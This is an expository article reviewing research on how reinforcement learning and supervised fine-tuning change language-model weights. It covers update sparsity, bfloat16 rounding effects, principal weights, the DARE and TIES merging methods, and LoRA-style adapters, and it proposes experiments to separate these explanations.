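A change made by fine-tuning is easier to remove cleanly than a feature or a connection, because resetting the weight to its earlier value undoes the change. Resetting every changed weight restores a model that already worked. Researchers can therefore test whether a newly trained skill depends on a few changes or many, and whether those changes are large. The size of a change is distinct from the size of the weight that changed.

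Most of the recent evidence comes from comparing two kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model usually writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

### Most weights seem to stay the same

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changed weights were spread across the layers, and nearly every matrix had a similar share of them.

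The researchers then repeated two RL runs, updating only the weights that had changed in the full run. Average scores were slightly higher than in the full runs, at 41.9% against 40.3% in one case and 72.2% against 69.8% in the other. The remaining weights evidently didn't have to change, although identifying them required a full run first.

Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the restricted runs ended with nearly the same weights as the full runs, with 94.0% and 90.5% of weights matching. Much of that agreement is automatic, because the weights they froze in the restricted runs were the ones that had ended up unchanged in the full runs.

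### Changes too small to store

These counts depend on how a computer stores a weight. Most language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with the numbers themselves. For values from $2^e$ up to $2^{e+1}$, it is

$$2^{\,e-7}$$

The gap between adjacent available numbers is about 0.0078 just above 1 and about 0.00006 near 0.01. If training adds 0.0001 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1, but the same addition to a weight of 0.01 takes it past the next available number and changes the stored value. A comparison of the stored weights would therefore show only one change, even though training moved both weights by the same amount.

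Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight, so small steps can add up until the rounded bfloat16 value changes. Adam, the standard optimiser, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whether its gradient is large or small. The table shows how long the bfloat16 value takes to change at a learning rate of 0.000003, if every step goes in the same direction and the 32-bit copy starts at the bfloat16 value.

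| Weight | Gap to the next stored number | Change needed to round up | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000038 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 0.000031 | About 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 0.00024 | About 80 |
| 1 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 | About 1,300 |

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured this effect in five models during RL at that learning rate. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were nonzero, but about 99% of the bfloat16 weights did not change. Between 95% and 98% of the weights were too large for a typical step to change them. Unchanged weights may therefore still have received gradients, including the roughly 70% in one run that Mukherjee and colleagues inferred training had left alone.

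Rounding mostly hides changes to large weights, but Mukherjee and colleagues' method of counting can also hide changes to small ones. They treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighboring bfloat16 values are closer together than that, so the rule can miss changes that the format did store. For example, a weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged.

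Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight. They count a weight as unchanged only if

$$|\hat{w} - w| \le 0.001 \cdot \max(|w|, |\hat{w}|)$$

where $w$ is the old value and $\hat{w}$ the new one. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers differ by more than 0.39%, so only identical values pass. This corrects the second error but not the first, because it still compares rounded weights.

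For some models, the share of weights counted as unchanged depends heavily on the rule used. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, used the fixed tolerance and found 77% of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR, a small model trained with RL on mathematics. Zhu and colleagues used a different rule and found 54% for the same model. For a related programming model, the two figures were 70% and 46%. When Mukherjee and colleagues tried a much tighter tolerance, one model's figure fell from 80.8% to 52.5%, but another's fell only from 68.5% to 68.1%.

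### Is reinforcement learning really different?

With the stricter rule, Zhu and colleagues still found that RL left far more weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.6% to 18.8%).

Part of this gap may come from the learning rate. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) lists the rates used to train several of the models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared. The supervised runs used 0.000002 to 0.00002, while two of the RL runs used 0.000001 and 0.0000005. One model's supervised training used 40 times the rate of its later RL stage. A higher rate makes larger updates, which push more weights past a rounding boundary, even if the two methods would otherwise change the same weights.

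The number of weights that fine-tuning changes also depends on the training text. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers generated by the model itself, 91% of the weights stayed the same. Preference training on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged, even though they class that method as RL. Training on text that the model already assigns high probability seems to require changing fewer weights, whether the method is supervised or RL.

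Two experiments suggest that most of the sparsity comes from rounding. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more changes would be large enough to store, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran the same RL training with 32-bit weights. The resulting models performed just as well, but their weight changes were not sparse.

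RL appears to change nearly every weight, mostly by very small amounts. A task may not need all of these changes, since the 16-bit runs reached the same performance without many of them. But the 16-bit models were trained separately and could compensate during training for whatever rounding removed. Resetting the smallest changes in a finished 32-bit model would test whether its performance depends on them.

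The optimiser also affects how many weights change. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain gradient descent, which doesn't adapt the step size for each weight, performs competitively in RL while changing far fewer weights than a version of Adam. A count of changed weights therefore depends on the optimiser and the number format as well as the task.

### Do the changes avoid large weights?

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding only exposes an underlying bias in which weights RL changes. To find what they call principal weights, they rebuild a matrix from its largest singular directions and pick the positions with the largest absolute values in the result. These positions stand in for weights with high loss curvature, which would take too much computation to measure directly. RL changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often.

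Rounding alone could produce this pattern. If training moved every weight by 0.00005, a weight of 0.01 would change in bfloat16 and a weight of 0.1 would not. Principal weights tend to be large, so they would appear to change less often even if training had moved them as far as the rest. Zhu and colleagues accept that changes to small weights are more likely to survive rounding, and they found that small principal weights accounted for much of the remaining overlap. Comparing the sizes of the changes in 32-bit weights would show whether training moves principal weights less or rounding hides their changes.

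They also tested whether the existing weights influence which positions change. In two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model, they rotated the value and output matrices of the attention heads so that the rotations cancelled out, and in one of these layers they also shuffled the heads. These edits did not change the function the model computed. After RL, the changed positions in the altered layers matched those from an ordinary run no better than chance, while the match stayed high in the untouched layers.

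This is good evidence that the locations depend on how the weights are laid out, and not just on what the model does. It's weaker evidence that curvature is the cause. Rotating a matrix also changes the sizes of its individual weights, which affects which ones are small enough to register a change. Shuffling the heads moves everything to new positions, so comparing the old positions would fail whether or not curvature is the cause.

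The singular values and directions provide some evidence that doesn't depend on counting changed weights. RL barely altered the singular values and hardly turned the largest singular directions, while supervised fine-tuning turned those directions much more. But a smaller change of any kind disturbs a matrix less. When a change turns a group of top singular directions, the sine of the angle is at most the change's largest singular value divided by the gap between the group's last singular value and the next one. If the change's largest singular value is 0.1 and the gap is 2, the angle is at most about 3 degrees. Showing that RL avoids these directions would require comparing RL and supervised changes of equal total size.

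### Training only the small weights

A more direct experiment chooses the weights in advance. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL on mathematics, allowing only some of its weights to change. These are its average scores on four mathematics tests:

| Weights free to change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
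| Small or non-principal | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |

Training the small or non-principal weights matched the full run most closely, both in final scores and in how fast the model's predictions moved away from those of the original model. Training only the principal weights did worst. The number of weights trained can't explain this, because training the same number of non-principal weights scored about 1.5 points higher.

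The most important result in the table is that the random group came within two points of the full run. The chosen weights therefore do well largely because many different sets of weights would. Gaps of one or two points could also come from chance differences between training runs. Rounding may have held back the principal-only run, since the model computes with rounded weights and the rounded values of large weights take longer to change.

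In this experiment, 59% of the weights count as small, so the result doesn't show that a handful of tiny weights is enough. The experiment also tests where a model *can* learn something new, but the skills it already had may depend on the large weights that stayed frozen.

### Deleting changes after training

Two methods from 2023 come closer than the work above to testing whether large weight changes matter more than small ones, because they delete changes from a model after fine-tuning. Their main purpose is model merging, which combines several fine-tuned versions of one model by adding up their changes.

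DARE deletes weight changes at random, each with probability $p$, and multiplies the remaining ones by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the expected total the same. With $p = 0.9$, one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size. Le Yu and colleagues, who introduced the method, reported that deleting 90% and sometimes 99% of the changes made by supervised fine-tuning had little effect on performance.

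A small calculation suggests that it would be wrong to dismiss nine out of ten changes as useless. It uses a hypothetical neuron with 1,000 incoming weights, each receiving an input of 1, so that the changes add up.

| The 1,000 changes | Total before | Total after DARE with $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.001 | 1 | About 1, give or take 0.09 |
| 0.001 in size, with random signs | Typically 0.03 either way | Off by about 0.09, three times the original total |
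| One of 1, the rest zero | 1 | 0 nine times out of ten, otherwise 10 |

DARE works when many weight changes do the same job, because a random tenth of them can then replace the full set. It would usually fail if the task depended on a single change. Its success is therefore evidence that the changes are redundant and that the skill doesn't depend on a few irreplaceable ones. Because DARE deletes changes regardless of their size, it doesn't show whether large or small changes contribute more to the skill.

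To merge fine-tuned models, TIES first trims the smallest changes in each model, often keeping only the largest 20%. For each weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total size of change across the models and averages the changes that have that sign. In the original experiments, keeping only the largest 20% reduced performance only slightly, so those changes were nearly sufficient for the tasks tested.

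Trimming to the largest 20% of the weight changes can keep most of what training did. If the changes follow a bell curve, that 20% holds about 65% of their total squared size. Trimming also doesn't test whether the large changes are necessary, which would require undoing the largest 20% and keeping the rest. DARE partly tests this because it deletes changes at random, including most of the large ones, but it also enlarges the changes that remain.

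These results come mainly from supervised fine-tuning and may not carry over to RL. Wu and colleagues merged two supervised 7-billion-parameter models and tested them on school mathematics. Every standard merging method, including TIES and DARE, beat the original models' average score. When they merged two RL models, every method scored below the original models' average. They attribute this to the RL models' weight changes pointing in almost unrelated directions.

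However, the supervised models started with low scores, so they had more room to improve. Merging also tests whether two sets of changes can coexist, not whether one set contains changes the model doesn't need. To test that, someone would have to delete some of the changes in a single RL model and rescale the rest.

### Adapters that start from large or small directions

Instead of changing a whole matrix, researchers can train an adapter, a small addition to a frozen model. The common type, LoRA, adds a product of two thin matrices:

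$$W' = W + BA$$

If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, the adapter can add at most 8 singular directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the adapter has about 66,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which adapters with a single direction per matrix matched full RL training.

Mukherjee and colleagues, by contrast, found that the weight changes from ordinary RL used more than 99% of the available directions. The two findings are compatible because a model can learn the task with far fewer directions than ordinary training changes. Rank also counts every direction with a nonzero singular value, however small, so even rounding errors scattered across a matrix can give it nearly full rank.

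PiSSA and MiLoRA, both from 2024, differ from LoRA in the adapter's starting values. PiSSA takes the largest singular directions out of the original matrix, uses them to initialize $B$ and $A$, and freezes the remainder. MiLoRA does the same with the smallest directions. Each method outperformed ordinary LoRA in supervised fine-tuning in its original paper, which suggests that the starting point does not show where a task has to be learned.

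The singular values of the starting directions also affect how fast the adapter learns. Each of the adapter's two factors starts at the square root of the singular value. For a singular value of 100, both factors are 10, and raising each by 0.001 changes their product by about 0.02. For a singular value of 0.01, both factors are 0.1, and the same step changes the product by about 0.0002. PiSSA therefore makes much larger changes to the matrix at the same learning rate. With either method, training can also turn the factors away from their starting directions.

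Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with LoRA under RL, using three adapter sizes and three learning rates on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. PiSSA gave no clear gain, and at the higher rates it often collapsed early. They found the same in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They conclude that training large singular directions is a poor fit for RL, but PiSSA's larger effective steps could also explain the collapses. Comparing the methods at equal amounts of change to the matrix would help distinguish these explanations, and adding MiLoRA would test the small directions.

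*SMoA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary adapters miss useful information in small singular directions. Its adapter divides the weight matrix into blocks and multiplies the learned changes by the original weights, which lets it change many more directions. On eight common-sense tests with Llama 2 7B, it averaged 80.1%, compared with 77.6% for a LoRA adapter with twice as many trainable parameters. This supports letting an adapter change more directions, but it doesn't show which ones produced the gain, because SMoA can change both large and small ones.

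Removing directions with small singular values damaged BERT more after fine-tuning than before, so a fine-tuned model can depend on these directions regardless of where its training began. A better test of whether size matters would split the weight change from fine-tuning, $W' - W$, into its own singular directions, then undo the largest and the smallest separately while leaving the original weights alone.
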